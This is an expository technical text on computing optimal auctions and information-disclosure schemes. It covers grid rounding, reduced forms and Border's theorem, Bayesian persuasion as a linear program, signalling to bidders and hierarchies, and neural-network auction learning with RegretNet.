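The designer has to round continuous values to a grid before writing the program, and the optimum on the grid can differ greatly from the true one. Jiang and colleagues divide [0,1] into k equal steps and round each value up to the top of its step. For two additive bidders and two items, the exact optimal DSIC revenue is:

| Grid points per item | Profiles | Optimal revenue on the grid |
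|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 1.5625 |
| 4 | 256 | 1.2275 |
| 8 | 4,096 | 1.0574 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1.0212 |

No auction can earn more than 0.892 with the continuous values, so the ten-point grid still overstates the optimum by at least 14 per cent. The two-point grid rounds every value up to 1/2 or 1. This is Yao's example at half the scale, so the optimal revenue on the grid is 1.5625, half of his 25/8. Similarly, the one-buyer example's revenue of 9/4 halves to 9/8 when a buyer's uniform values are rounded up, although the true optimum for that buyer is only about 0.549.

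Rounding up adds half a step to the average value of each item. It also puts many buyers at exactly the same value, so the seller can set a price equal to their full value. With one buyer and one item, the best revenue on a grid with an even number k of points is 1/4 + 1/(2k), which is 0.5 for two points, 0.3 for ten and 0.26 for fifty. The error shrinks in proportion to the step. The errors in the table follow roughly the same pattern, at about 1.4/k. At that rate, getting within 0.01 of the true optimum would take about 140 points per item and nearly 400 million profiles.

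An auction that is optimal on the grid may also perform badly with real bidders. The grid solution for one buyer is to sell the pair at 3/2. A buyer with two uniform values accepts only if they add up to at least 3/2, which happens with probability 1/8, so the seller earns 3/16 instead of the 9/8 computed on the grid. With several bidders, a seller who rounds each bid up before applying the computed rule may charge bidders more than their value. Jiang and colleagues proved that, for uniform values, the optimum on a rounded-up grid is never below the continuous optimum, so the grid figure is a valid but loose upper bound.

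### Reduced forms

The BIC program can be made much smaller because a bidder deciding whether to lie cares only about their average chance of winning each item and their average payment, given their report. The *reduced form* of an auction lists these average chances for every bidder and type. With ten values, two bidders and two items, it contains 400 chances. Adding the 200 average payments gives a program with 600 unknowns instead of 60,000.

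Some lists of winning chances are impossible to deliver. Suppose two bidders compete for one item, and each independently has a high or a low type with equal chance. The seller cannot promise each high type a 0.9 chance of winning. The item would then go to a high type with probability 2 × 1/2 × 0.9 = 0.9, but a high type is present only with probability 3/4, so the seller can promise each high type at most a 3/4 chance.

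The economist Kim Border proved in 1991 that, when all bidders are alike, tests of this kind are enough. Each test sets a threshold and considers the types whose promised chance of winning is at least that high. The probability that the item goes to one of these types must not exceed the probability that at least one bidder has such a type. If the promises pass every test, some auction delivers them. Later theorems covered bidders who differ by allowing a separate threshold for each bidder, which raised the number of tests to about Tⁿ for T types and n bidders.

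Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg (2011), in *A Constructive Approach to Reduced-Form Auctions with Applications to Multi-Item Mechanism Design*, reduced this check to nT tests. One of their examples shows why a single threshold on the promised chances, common to all bidders, is not enough. Bidder 1 is a high type with probability 1/8, and the seller promises that type a 5/8 chance of winning and the low type nothing. Bidder 2 is equally likely to be high or low, and the seller promises the high type a certain win and the low type a 3/4 chance. The item would then be sold with probability 61/64, and the promises pass every test with a common threshold. But bidder 2's high type always wins and is present half the time, so bidder 1 has at most a 1/2 chance of winning, less than the promised 5/8.

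Cai and colleagues correct this by multiplying each type's promised chance by the probability that the same bidder has a type with an equal or lower promise. The corrected figures are 1 for bidder 2's high type, 5/8 for bidder 1's high type and 3/8 for bidder 2's low type. A common threshold of 5/8 now picks out the two high types. The seller has promised them the item with total probability 1/2 + 5/64 = 37/64, but at least one of them is present with probability only 36/64, so the promises correctly fail the test.

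The tests depend on how the promised chances rank, so the designer cannot write down a short list of them in advance. The solver instead proposes a reduced form, and a separate routine sorts the corrected chances and looks for a test that the reduced form fails. If there is one, the solver adds the corresponding inequality and tries again. This process finds an exactly optimal BIC auction for additive bidders in time polynomial in the numbers of bidders, items and types.

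To run the auction, the seller needs a rule that gives each bidder the promised chances of winning. For each item, the seller randomly picks a ranking of bidders and types from a short list, then gives the item to whoever ranks highest among those present, or keeps it if nobody ranks high enough. The seller can allocate each item separately, although a bidder's chance of winning one item may depend on their value for the other.

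The method avoids exponential growth with the number of bidders but not with the number of items. A bidder with ten possible values for each of ten independent items has ten billion types, and the reduced form has an entry for each type.

It also relies on there being no limits on which items a bidder can win together. If each bidder can take only one item, promises that are feasible for each item separately may be impossible to keep together. *Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design* (2012) handles such limits by putting a weight on each promised chance and computing the largest expected total weight that any permitted allocation can reach. The promises are feasible if their weighted total stays within this maximum for every choice of weights, and infeasible otherwise. Computing the maximum means maximising welfare, for which good algorithms often exist. An exact analogue of Border's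 theorem is probably out of reach for many such settings. *Public projects, Boolean functions and the borders of Border's theorem* (2015) proves that none exists in a computationally useful form for general matroids, a broad class of limits on who can win together, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists think unlikely.

Reduced forms do not help with DSIC, because a DSIC auction must make truthful reporting optimal for every combination of rivals' reports, and a reduced form contains only averages over those combinations. The exact DSIC program therefore still needs separate unknowns for each of the k^(nm) profiles.

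## Computing an optimal signalling scheme

Linear programming can also find the best rule for releasing information. The unknowns are the probabilities of making each recommendation, and obedience constraints replace the truthfulness constraints of an auction.

The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant, and both think the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

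The prosecutor designs the investigation by choosing which witnesses to call and which tests to order. The judge knows this design, and the prosecutor must by law report the result in full. The prosecutor therefore cannot lie, but can choose a test that sometimes incriminates the innocent. The judge always acquits if the investigation reveals nothing, and convicts 30 per cent of the time if it reveals the truth.

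### Solving the obedience program

Let p(G, convict) be the probability that the defendant is guilty and the investigation recommends conviction, and define the other three probabilities in the same way, with I for innocent. The program is:

maximise p(G, convict) + p(I, convict)

subject to p(G, convict) + p(G, acquit) = 0.3 and p(I, convict) + p(I, acquit) = 0.7,

p(G, convict) ≥ p(I, convict),

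p(I, acquit) ≥ p(G, acquit),

with all four probabilities non-negative. The equalities fix the prior, which is the only difference between this program and the one for Stackelberg commitment. The inequalities are the judge's obedience constraints.

The obedience constraint on convictions limits the objective to at most 2p(G, convict), which is at most 0.6. The prosecutor reaches this bound by recommending conviction for every guilty defendant and for each innocent one with probability 3/7, which gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of the convicted defendants are then innocent, so the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting.

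The judge knows all this and still does best to obey, but gains nothing from the investigation. The verdict is correct with probability 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, the same as if the judge had acquitted everyone.

### The same answer from beliefs

Kamenica and Gentzkow solve the problem by looking at μ, the probability of guilt that the judge assigns after the investigation. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 if μ is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. Each investigation produces a distribution of μ, and by Bayes' rule its mean must equal the prior of 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction, so for any distribution with that mean, there is an investigation that produces it.

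The prosecutor's average payoff from a spread of beliefs is a weighted average of heights on the payoff graph. The highest payoff available at each prior is therefore given by the graph's *concave envelope*, the lowest concave curve that never falls below it. Here the envelope rises from 0 along the line 2μ, reaches 1 at μ = 0.5 and stays there. At a prior of 0.3 its height is 0.6. The line touches the graph at 0 and 0.5, so the optimal scheme produces these two beliefs, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. An innocent defendant is then convicted with probability 0.5 × 0.6/0.7 = 3/7, as before.

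The two methods agree because they describe the same signalling schemes using different variables. Dividing p(G, convict) and p(I, convict) by their sum gives the judge's belief after a recommendation to convict, and the sum is the weight on that belief. The obedience constraints ensure that the recommended action is optimal at each belief, and the prior constraints ensure that the weighted average of the beliefs is 0.3.

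The proof that 0.6 is optimal used the constraint on guilty defendants twice and never used the one on innocent defendants, so the dual variables are 2 for guilt and 0 for innocence. Their average at belief μ is 2μ, which is the line above. In any such problem, the dual program assigns a value to each state so that the average value at every belief is at least the sender's payoff there. The lowest such average at the prior is the height of the envelope there.

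If the payoff graph is concave, the sender does best to reveal nothing, and if it is convex, to reveal everything. But one can draw the graph for only two or three states. If the sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's expected value of some number, one can draw the payoff against that expected value instead. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this graph correctly indicates whether persuasion helps but may overstate the gain. For example, suppose the number is −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance and the sender's payoff is the square of the expected value. The envelope is 1 everywhere, because the square is 1 at both ends. But the sender's best scheme, full disclosure, earns only 2/3, because the number is 0 a third of the time.

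The commitment in this model is sometimes realistic. For example, medical journals require researchers to register a trial before they enrol patients. When the sender cannot commit, the computed value is still a useful upper bound, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives the sender a larger gain.

### One receiver with many options

The program has one unknown for each pair of a state and an action, so it is small if there are few states. But a state often describes several options at once. If an investor can choose among 30 stocks and each stock is one of three types, there are about 200 trillion states.

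Dughmi and Xu give an example with two stocks, each independently poor, moderate or hot with equal chance. The short-term return is 0 for a poor stock, slightly over 1 for a moderate one and 2 for a hot one. The long-term return is 1 for a moderate stock and 0 for the others. The investor cares only about the short term and the adviser only about the long term. If the investor learns everything, they buy a hot stock whenever there is one, and the adviser gets 1/3 on average, the same as if the investor learns nothing.

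The best scheme recommends the moderate stock if there is exactly one, and otherwise recommends a stock at random. The investor then buys a moderate stock whenever one exists, which happens with probability 5/9. The investor follows the recommendation because, when only one stock is moderate, the other returns 0 or 2 with equal chance, or 1 on average, which is slightly less than the moderate stock returns.

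If the options are independent and identically distributed, as here, Dughmi and Xu find the optimal scheme in time polynomial in the number of options and types. They treat a recommendation as the sale of a single item, with the options as bidders, and work with its reduced form, the probability that an option of each type is recommended. In the example, a moderate stock has a 5/6 chance of being recommended and any other stock a 1/3 chance. These chances determine the adviser's payoff and whether the investor obeys, because the stocks are alike and the prior then fixes how likely each type is for the stock not recommended. The program needs only one unknown per type, with Border's theorem giving the constraints on which chances are possible. Moderate stocks are recommended with total probability 2 × 1/3 × 5/6 = 5/9, which is the maximum possible because it equals the probability that at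 least one stock is moderate.

A simpler scheme labels each option "high" or "low" without looking at the others. Dughmi and Xu solve the program without Border's conditions, then label each of n options high with probability 1/n. For the two stocks, the adviser can label every moderate stock high and any other stock high with probability 1/4. A stock labelled high is then moderate with probability 2/3, and at least one stock is labelled high with probability 3/4, so the adviser gets 1/2, compared with 5/9 from the best scheme. For any number of options with non-negative payoffs, this method guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the optimum. Several advisers who each know about only one stock could therefore use it and get the same guarantee.

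The connection with auctions no longer holds if the options are independent but have different distributions. Dughmi and Xu prove that computing the sender's optimal payoff is then #P-hard, although Border's theorem does extend to bidders with different type distributions. A bidder cares about their own chance of winning, not about the losers' types. A receiver compares the recommended option with each of the others, so the designer must also know what the recommendation implies about the options not recommended. Dughmi and Xu leave open whether a sender could draw recommendations from the optimal scheme without computing its value.

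The prior may also be available only through samples, such as those from a simulator or a database of past cases. The sender then observes the actual state, draws more states from the prior, solves one linear program that treats all of these states as equally likely, and makes the recommendation that the solution gives for the actual state. To the receiver, the actual state is another random draw, so the incentive to obey on the sample also holds under the true prior, though the receiver may lose a small amount ε by obeying. The sender's payoff is within ε of the optimum, and the running time is polynomial in the number of options and 1/ε.

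The sender cannot avoid this small loss to the receiver without reducing their own payoff. Suppose that buying a product almost always costs the receiver a billionth of a pound, but there may be a one-in-a-billion chance that it gains them one pound instead. If that chance exists, the sender can always recommend buying and the receiver will obey. If it does not, the receiver should never buy. A sample of a million states will almost certainly look the same in both cases, so the sender must either recommend buying, which may cost the receiver a billionth of a pound, or give up almost every sale.

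A receiver may also choose a combination of elements, such as the links in a route through a network. *Algorithmic Bayesian persuasion with combinatorial actions* (Fujii and Sakaue, 2021) proves that guaranteeing any constant fraction of the sender's optimum is NP-hard in this setting, even for some special cases of paths. It also gives a polynomial-time algorithm for choices with a matroid structure when the number of states is fixed.

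### Sources that cannot see one another's data

Labelling options separately works well when the receiver will choose only one, because the receiver can ignore those with low labels. It works less well when the receiver cares about a total. *Persuasion by Parts* (Jia, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a designer who sets the reporting rules of several sources, each observing one part of the total. An example is a system vendor whose suppliers each test only their own component. The parts are independent, and the receiver acts if the expected total, given all the reports, reaches a cutoff.

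Suppose there are two independent parts, each worth 1 or −2 with equal chance, and the receiver acts if the expected total is at least 0. An observer who saw both parts could report good news unless both were −2. After good news, the total is 2, −1 or −1 with equal chance, which averages 0, so the receiver acts with probability 3/4. Separate sources that each see one part cannot reach this probability. If each reports good news with probability 3/4, so that its part averages 0 after a good report, the receiver acts only when both reports are good, which has probability 9/16. In the best separate scheme, one source reveals nothing, so its part is worth −1/2 on average. The other reports good news whenever its part is 1 and a fifth of the time when it is −2, so its part is worth 1/2 on average after a good report. The receiver acts on that report, which occurs with probability 3/5.

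Let q be the probability of action when one observer sees everything. Jia and colleagues prove that separate sources can achieve a probability of at least q²/36, however many sources there are and whatever the distributions of the parts. The obvious method, in which every source reports good news with probability q, guarantees only qⁿ for n sources. In their scheme, each source usually reveals its exact value, and the expected number of good-news reports is only q/6. Each good-news report is strong enough to bring the total up to the cutoff if the other parts together are in the top q/3 of their distribution. The probability that this happens and that no other source reports good news is at least (q/6)(q/3 − q/6) = q²/36. If the sources have too few good outcomes to make such strong reports, revealing every value exactly achieves more than q²/36.

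The constant is loose (the bound for the two-part example is 1/64), but no guarantee can use a lower power than the square. Suppose one part is worth 51 with probability 0.0001 and the other 0.99 with probability 1/2, both are otherwise worth 0, and the cutoff is 1. An observer who sees both parts can send the same signal whenever either has positive value, and the receiver then acts half the time. The first part is worth 0.0051 on average, enough to add the missing 0.01 in the half of cases where the second is worth 0.99. But a source that sees only the first part doesn't know which cases these are. About half of its good news comes when the second part is worth 0, so the receiver acts at most 26 per cent of the time.

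The designer need not know the receiver's cutoff. Jia and colleagues construct one scheme from the prior alone that guarantees nearly the square for every cutoff, and they show that such schemes can be computed in polynomial time. The guarantee requires the parts to be independent. If they are correlated, an observer who sees everything may get the receiver to act half the time while two separate sources achieve almost nothing. Jia and colleagues developed the proofs largely with AI systems, mainly OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, then restructured and verified them.

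### Several receivers

When there are several receivers, whose payoffs may depend on one another's actions, a recommendation must take account of both the state and the other recommendations. An outcome is then a joint distribution over states and combinations of actions. *The Core of Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) defines a *Bayes correlated equilibrium* as an outcome that satisfies every receiver's obedience constraint and preserves the prior probabilities of the states. Bergemann and Morris showed in 2016 that these are exactly the outcomes that can arise in equilibrium under some information structure. The constraints are linear, so designing information for many receivers is also a linear program.

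The concept is also useful to an analyst who knows the game but not what the players knew. In the prosecutor's example, the judge's conviction rate can be anything from 0 to 0.6. An analyst who observed a rate of 0.7 could conclude that the assumed prior or payoffs were wrong, because no information structure could produce that rate.

In this definition, the mediator knows the state. *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (2021) contrasts it with communication equilibrium, in which the mediator must rely on the players' reports. A designer who relies on reports also needs constraints that give players an incentive to report truthfully, as in Myerson's general program.

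The program has one unknown for each state and combination of actions, so 30 receivers with two actions each give over a billion unknowns per state. How many of these unknowns a designer can avoid depends on the sender's goal and on who sees which messages.

*Designing Information in a Forest* (Zabarnyi, 2026) gives an example in which the second factor matters. A supplier's product is good or bad with equal chance. Manager 1 buys if their probability that it is good is at least 1/2, and managers 2 and 3 buy if theirs is at least 2/3. The supplier gets 1 if at least two of the three managers buy, and 0 otherwise.

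With private messages, the supplier always succeeds. Manager 1 hears nothing and buys. If the product is good, the supplier recommends it to both other managers, and if it is bad, to one of them at random. A manager who receives the recommendation believes the product is good with probability (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3 and buys. With a public message, all three managers hold the same belief, which must reach 2/3 for two of them to buy. Since beliefs average to 1/2, the supplier succeeds with probability at most 3/4.

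Private messages also make the computation easier. If the receivers do not affect one another's payoffs and the sender only wants as many of them as possible to buy, the sender can solve a separate small problem for each receiver.

A public message links these problems because every manager sees it. Suppose a product comes in many versions, each the favourite of a different manager, and some versions clash. A manager gains 1 from buying if the product is their favourite version, loses 2 if it is a version that clashes with their favourite, and loses a tiny amount if it is any other. Two managers whose favourites clash will never both buy, because each would have to think their own favourite at least twice as likely as the other's. Any group without clashes will buy if they think their favourites equally likely and the rest impossible. Finding the belief that persuades the most managers therefore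 means finding the largest group without clashes, which is the NP-hard maximum independent set problem. The sender's best payoff is a concave function of the prior, so it is easy to maximise over priors. An algorithm that quickly found the best public scheme for every prior could therefore also be used to find the largest group.

Dughmi and Xu proved in *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* (2016) that guaranteeing even a constant fraction of the best public scheme's payoff is NP-hard. *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) relaxes the problem to finding a scheme that is almost optimal and that receivers almost want to obey. This version takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. Under a standard assumption about the difficulty of logic problems, no algorithm can do fundamentally better.

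### Messages that supervisors can read

In many organisations, communication is partly private and partly public, because a supervisor can read what subordinates receive. In Zabarnyi's example, suppose manager 1 supervises the other two and sees their messages. Under the private scheme, manager 1 then learns whether the product is good, since recommendations to both subordinates mean that it is. The supplier therefore succeeds only when the product is good, which is half the time.

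The best scheme succeeds with probability 5/6. If the product is good, the supplier sends strong recommendations to both subordinates with probability 1/3, and otherwise sends a strong one to a randomly chosen subordinate and a weak one to the other. If the product is bad, the supplier admits this with probability 1/3, and otherwise sends one strong and one weak recommendation, again at random. A subordinate who gets a strong recommendation believes the product is good with probability 2/3 and buys. The supervisor who sees one strong and one weak recommendation thinks the product is equally likely to be good or bad, and also buys. The supplier therefore fails only when it admits that the product is bad.

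Zabarnyi studies *forests*, hierarchies in which each person has at most one direct supervisor. The product is either good or bad, and each person either buys it or does not. The supplier's goal may be *supermodular*, meaning an extra buyer is worth more when others are already buying, or *submodular*, meaning an extra buyer is worth less. The depth h is the largest number of supervisors above anyone.

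| Supplier's goal | Private messages | Forest of depth h |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed value for each buyer | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Depends only on the number of buyers | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Supermodular | Polynomial | Hard to approximate closely; 1/(h + 1) of the optimum guaranteed |
| Submodular | About 63 per cent guaranteed, and NP-hard to improve on | About 63 per cent divided by h + 1 guaranteed |

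When the supplier's goal depends only on the number of buyers, Zabarnyi's algorithm keeps track of two numbers for each person: their belief, and how many of the people below them buy. It needs to consider only beliefs at which someone becomes willing to buy, plus 0 and 1. The linear program still has exponentially many unknowns, but its dual has few. The algorithm can check the dual's constraints by working up the hierarchy from the bottom. The resulting scheme may use exponentially many messages, but the supplier can draw from it quickly.

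Supermodular goals are hard to optimise even if the organisation consists of separate chains of three people. Zabarnyi proves that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can get within an arbitrary fraction ε of the optimum in time polynomial in both the problem's size and 1/ε. The proof is a reduction from Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them.

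The guarantee for submodular goals comes from a scheme in which the supplier picks one level of the hierarchy at random, announces it, and uses the private scheme on that level only. People at the same level never see one another's messages, so the private scheme still works. One of the h + 1 levels must account for at least 1/(h + 1) of the private optimum, and the supplier cannot do better under any hierarchy than with private messages.

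The positive results depend on the forest structure. If people can have several direct supervisors, the problem is hard to approximate closely, even with only two levels and a payoff that depends on the number of buyers and takes only three values. In Zabarnyi's proof, the subordinates buy only if they are certain that the product is good, while their supervisors buy if they learn nothing. Convincing a subordinate means telling their supervisors the truth, so the supplier loses those supervisors as buyers when the product is bad. The supplier therefore wants to find a group of subordinates who have few supervisors between them, which is NP-hard.

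### What a seller should tell bidders

Information about an item affects how bidders compete for it. Suppose an item is equally likely to be either of two kinds. Bidder 1 values the first kind at 1 and the second at 0, and bidder 2 values them the other way round. The seller knows the kind and runs a second-price auction. If the seller reveals the kind, one bidder bids 1 and the other 0, so the seller earns 0. If the seller hides it, both bid 1/2 and the seller earns 1/2.

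*Mixture Selection, Mechanism Design, and Signaling* (2015) sets out the general model. The seller commits to a signalling scheme, learns which kind of item is for sale, and sends all the bidders the same message. Each bidder then bids what they expect the item to be worth. *Signaling Schemes for Revenue Maximization* (Emek, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) introduced the problem and motivated it with the sale of advertising space, where the website knows more about the visitor than the advertisers do.

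A seller can sometimes earn more by partly revealing the item's kind than by hiding it. If there are three equally likely kinds and three bidders, each of whom wants a different one, hiding the kind earns 1/3. Grouping two of the kinds and revealing the third also earns 1/3, because the seller gets 1/2 two times out of three and nothing otherwise. But if the seller names two kinds, the true one and one of the others at random, two bidders each expect the item to be worth 1/2, and the seller always earns 1/2.

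*Send Mixed Signals* (2012) considers such random messages, while Emek and colleagues had the seller announce a fixed group of kinds. Finding the best fixed grouping is NP-hard, but randomisation turns the problem into a linear program if the seller knows the bidders' values. The seller needs at most one message for each pair of bidders. Let x(P, j) be the probability that the item is of kind j and the seller sends the message for pair P. The program is:

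maximise Σ r(P) over all pairs P

subject to r(P) ≤ Σ x(P, j) vᵢⱼ for both bidders i in the pair, with the sum over kinds j,

where vᵢⱼ is bidder i's value for kind j, the x(P, j) are non-negative, and for each kind they add up over pairs to its prior probability. The second-highest bid is never less than the smaller of any two bids, so the seller earns at least r(P) from each message. One message per pair is enough because merging two messages that share the same top two bidders cannot lower revenue.

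*Send Mixed Signals* raises the objection that a seller in this model who knows everyone's values could earn more by posting a price. In both examples, the seller could reveal the kind and charge 1 to the bidder who wants it. The paper answers that second-price revenue is comparable to posted-price revenue unless one bidder's values dominate the others'. Emek and colleagues proved that computing the best scheme is hard in general if the seller knows only the distribution of the bidders' values. The algorithm in *Mixture Selection, Mechanism Design, and Signaling* gets within any fixed amount of the best revenue in polynomial time.

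A seller who can choose the selling rules as well as the information can earn much more. Take two bidders with independent values uniform on [0,1], and suppose they can learn their values only through the seller. The seller tells bidder A only whether their value is at least 1/2 and, if it is, offers them the item for 3/4. Otherwise, the seller offers it for 1/2 to bidder B, who has learned nothing. Each price equals the bidder's expected value, so the bidder is willing to accept, and the seller earns 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/8 on average. The optimal auction for fully informed bidders earns 5/12, and no seller could earn more than 2/3, the average of the higher of the two values.

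Dirk Bergemann and Martin Pesendorfer analysed this joint problem in *Information Structures in Optimal Auctions* (2007). They proved that the optimal scheme divides each bidder's values into finitely many intervals and tells the bidder only which interval their value is in. It treats bidders differently even if they have the same prior. The seller can implement it with a sequence of take-it-or-leave-it offers, as in the example.

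### A mediator who sells information and access

An estate agent may not know a house's true quality or what a buyer would pay for it, but can ask both sides and charge for arranging the sale. *Revenue Maximization Mechanisms for an Uninformed Mediator with Communication Abilities* (Fan and Shen, 2024) studies a mediator of this kind. The seller privately knows the item's quality, and the buyer privately knows their taste. They cannot trade without the mediator, who can recommend a trade but cannot force it.

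Fan and Shen prove that a mediator who takes one report from each side and then recommends trade or no trade can earn as much as one who holds many rounds of private conversation with them. The buyer's fee depends only on the buyer's report, and the payment to the seller only on the seller's report, because otherwise the amounts would reveal something about the other side. Under a regularity condition like Myerson's, the mediator recommends trade when the buyer's type is above a threshold that depends on the quality.

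Suppose that quality q and taste t are independent and uniform on [0,1], and that the item is worth q to the seller and t + 1.5q to the buyer. Trade is always worthwhile, but the mediator applies Myerson's correction to both sides, which lowers the buyer's value to 2t − 1 + 1.5q and raises the seller's cost to 2q. Trade therefore happens only if t is at least 1/2 + q/4, which occurs 37.5 per cent of the time, and the mediator earns 7/48, or about 0.146. Sellers with better items sell less often, as Fan and Shen found in general.

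The recommendation gives the buyer information about the item. A buyer with taste t = 0.55 receives a recommendation to trade only if the quality is at most 0.2, so they expect the item to be worth 0.55 + 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.70. They pay 0.675. A seller with quality 0.1 receives about 0.787, so the mediator loses about 0.11 when these two trade. Fan and Shen point out that an optimal mediator may lose money on some trades. Each side's payment depends on all the partners they might have met, and the mediator makes up the loss on other pairs. For example, the mediator earns about 0.59 when the same seller trades with a buyer with t = 0.9.

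## Learning an auction with a neural network

*Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017; journal version Duetting, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced RegretNet, which replaces the linear program's table of unknowns with neural networks. These networks are formulas that turn bids into an allocation and payments, using many adjustable numbers called *weights*. A computer adjusts the weights to raise revenue on profiles drawn from the prior.

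Dütting and colleagues compared RegretNet with the linear program on two additive bidders and three items with values uniform on [0,1]. With only five values per item, the program had about 100,000 unknowns and four million constraints and took 69 hours to solve. When they rounded uniform values to this grid and applied the solution, bidders could gain 0.019 on average by misreporting, and some paid more than their items were worth to them. RegretNet took about nine hours and never charged truthful bidders more than their items were worth to them. Its bidders could gain less than 0.001 on average by misreporting.

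### The two networks

For additive bidders, the input is every bidder's bid for every item. The allocation network uses these bids to compute a score for each bidder and item, plus a score for the seller keeping each item. It then applies a softmax to each item's scores, which raises e to each score and divides by the total to give probabilities. Scores of 2 and 1 for two bidders and 0 for the seller become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the network's weights are, so the seller never allocates an item more than once.

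The payment network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that fraction of the reported value of their allocation. Suppose a bidder has a 0.6 chance of getting an item they value at 0.8 and a 0.2 chance of getting one they value at 0.5. The allocation is worth 0.58 to them, and with a fraction of 0.75 they pay 0.435. Because the fraction is at most 1, a truthful bidder never pays more than their allocation is worth, so IR also holds for any network weights.

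With unit-demand bidders, the allocation must also give each bidder at most one item. The allocation network computes two sets of scores, normalises one across bidders and the other across items, and uses the smaller of the two results for each bidder and item. By a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann, the seller can carry out any table of probabilities produced this way as a lottery over assignments.

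### Regret as a penalty

This design does not guarantee truthfulness, so the training has to encourage it. A bidder's *ex post regret* at a profile v is the most they could gain by misreporting while the other reports stay fixed:

rgtᵢ(v) = max uᵢ(vᵢ; vᵢ′, v₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(vᵢ; vᵢ, v₋ᵢ), with the maximum over reports vᵢ′,

where v₋ᵢ is the others' values and uᵢ is the bidder's utility given their true value and all the reports. RegretNet uses the average of this quantity over the prior. If the average is zero for every bidder, the auction is DSIC, except perhaps on a set of profiles with probability zero.

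Without the penalty, a network trained only to raise revenue from truthful bids would learn to charge the winner its full bid, as a first-price auction does. With two bidders and uniform values, truthful bids in a first-price auction would raise 2/3 on average, compared with 5/12 from the optimal auction. But a bidder with value v who knew the rival had bid a lower amount w could gain almost v − w by bidding just above w, so each bidder's average regret is 1/6.

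The training therefore minimises

−revenue + Σ λᵢ rgtᵢ + (ρ/2)(Σ rgtᵢ)²,

where the multiplier λᵢ is a price per unit of regret and ρ penalises large regrets more heavily. Suppose a seller with one item and one buyer with a uniform value always sells at the reported value. Truthful reports would bring in 1/2, but the buyer could report 0, so average regret is also 1/2. Ignoring the squared term, this rule scores 1/2 − λ/2, against 1/4 for the honest price of 1/2. The honest price wins only if λ is above 1/2.

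Instead of guessing the right multiplier, Dütting and colleagues raise it during training, a technique called the augmented Lagrangian method. Their loop has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of 128 value profiles from the training sample.
2. For each bidder and profile, take a trial misreport and move it 25 times in the direction that most increases the bidder's utility (*gradient ascent*). The final gain is the estimated regret.
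3. Holding these misreports fixed, change the weights of both networks slightly to reduce the penalised objective.
4. After every 100 batches, raise each λᵢ by ρ times that bidder's estimated regret.

They ran this loop for up to 80 passes through 640,000 profiles, increasing ρ every two passes. The multipliers keep growing while regret remains, so the early passes mostly raise revenue and the later ones mostly reduce regret. For the final test they drew 10,000 new profiles and searched for misreports more thoroughly, taking 2,000 steps from each of 1,000 random starting misreports.

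### Known and unknown auctions

Dütting and colleagues tested RegretNet on five settings with one buyer and two items, where economists had already proved which auction is optimal. Average regret was below 0.001 in all five.

| Buyer and values | Optimal revenue | RegretNet revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, uniform on [0,1] | 0.550 | 0.554 |
| Additive, uniform on [4,16] and [4,7] | 9.781 | 9.734 |
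| Additive, uniform on the triangle with corners (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) | 0.388 | 0.392 |
| Unit-demand, uniform on [0,1] | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| Unit-demand, uniform on [2,3] | 2.137 | 2.137 |

The learned allocation rules also resemble the optimal ones, including the lottery in the second row. In the first and third rows, RegretNet earns more than the optimal auction, which is possible only because the learned auction is not quite truthful.

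The optimal auction is unknown for two additive bidders and two items with values uniform on [0,1]. RegretNet's reported revenue in this setting was 0.878, compared with 0.860 and 0.862 for the best auctions from two families of truthful auctions. Dütting and colleagues argued that RegretNet's regret was so small that it was unlikely to explain the difference. The best truthful auction found by 2026 earns about 0.876, which largely supports their argument.

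The evidence is weaker for larger auctions. With five bidders and ten items, a network trained this way earns about 6.75, while ten separate Myerson auctions earn 6.72. The five bidders' average regrets add up to about 0.024, nearly as much as the apparent gain of 0.03. With three bidders, the gain over separate auctions is about 0.21 and the total regret is only 0.005.

### How the training goes wrong

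The penalty schedule has five settings: the starting values of λ and ρ, the size of the increases in ρ, and how often λ and ρ each change. Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg (2020), in *Auction Learning as a Two-Player Game*, took the schedules that Dütting and colleagues had tuned for three auctions and tried each schedule on all three auctions. The table gives revenue, with average regret per bidder in brackets.

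| Auction | Schedule for 1 bidder, 2 items | Schedule for 3 bidders, 10 items | Schedule for 5 bidders, 10 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bidder, 2 items | 0.552 (0.0001) | 0.573 (0.0012) | 0.332 (0.0179) |
| 3 bidders, 10 items | 4.825 (0.0007) | 5.527 (0.0017) | 5.880 (0.0047) |
| 5 bidders, 10 items | 4.768 (0.0006) | 5.424 (0.0033) | 6.749 (0.0047) |

If the penalty grows too fast, the network doesn't find good auctions. Using the smallest auction's schedule for the largest auction reduces revenue by 30 per cent. A penalty that grows too slowly can raise the stated revenue by making the auction less truthful. The 0.573 in the top row is 4 per cent above the most a truthful auction can earn. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) uses a simpler rule that strengthens the penalty when regret is above 0.0001 and weakens it when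 regret is below.

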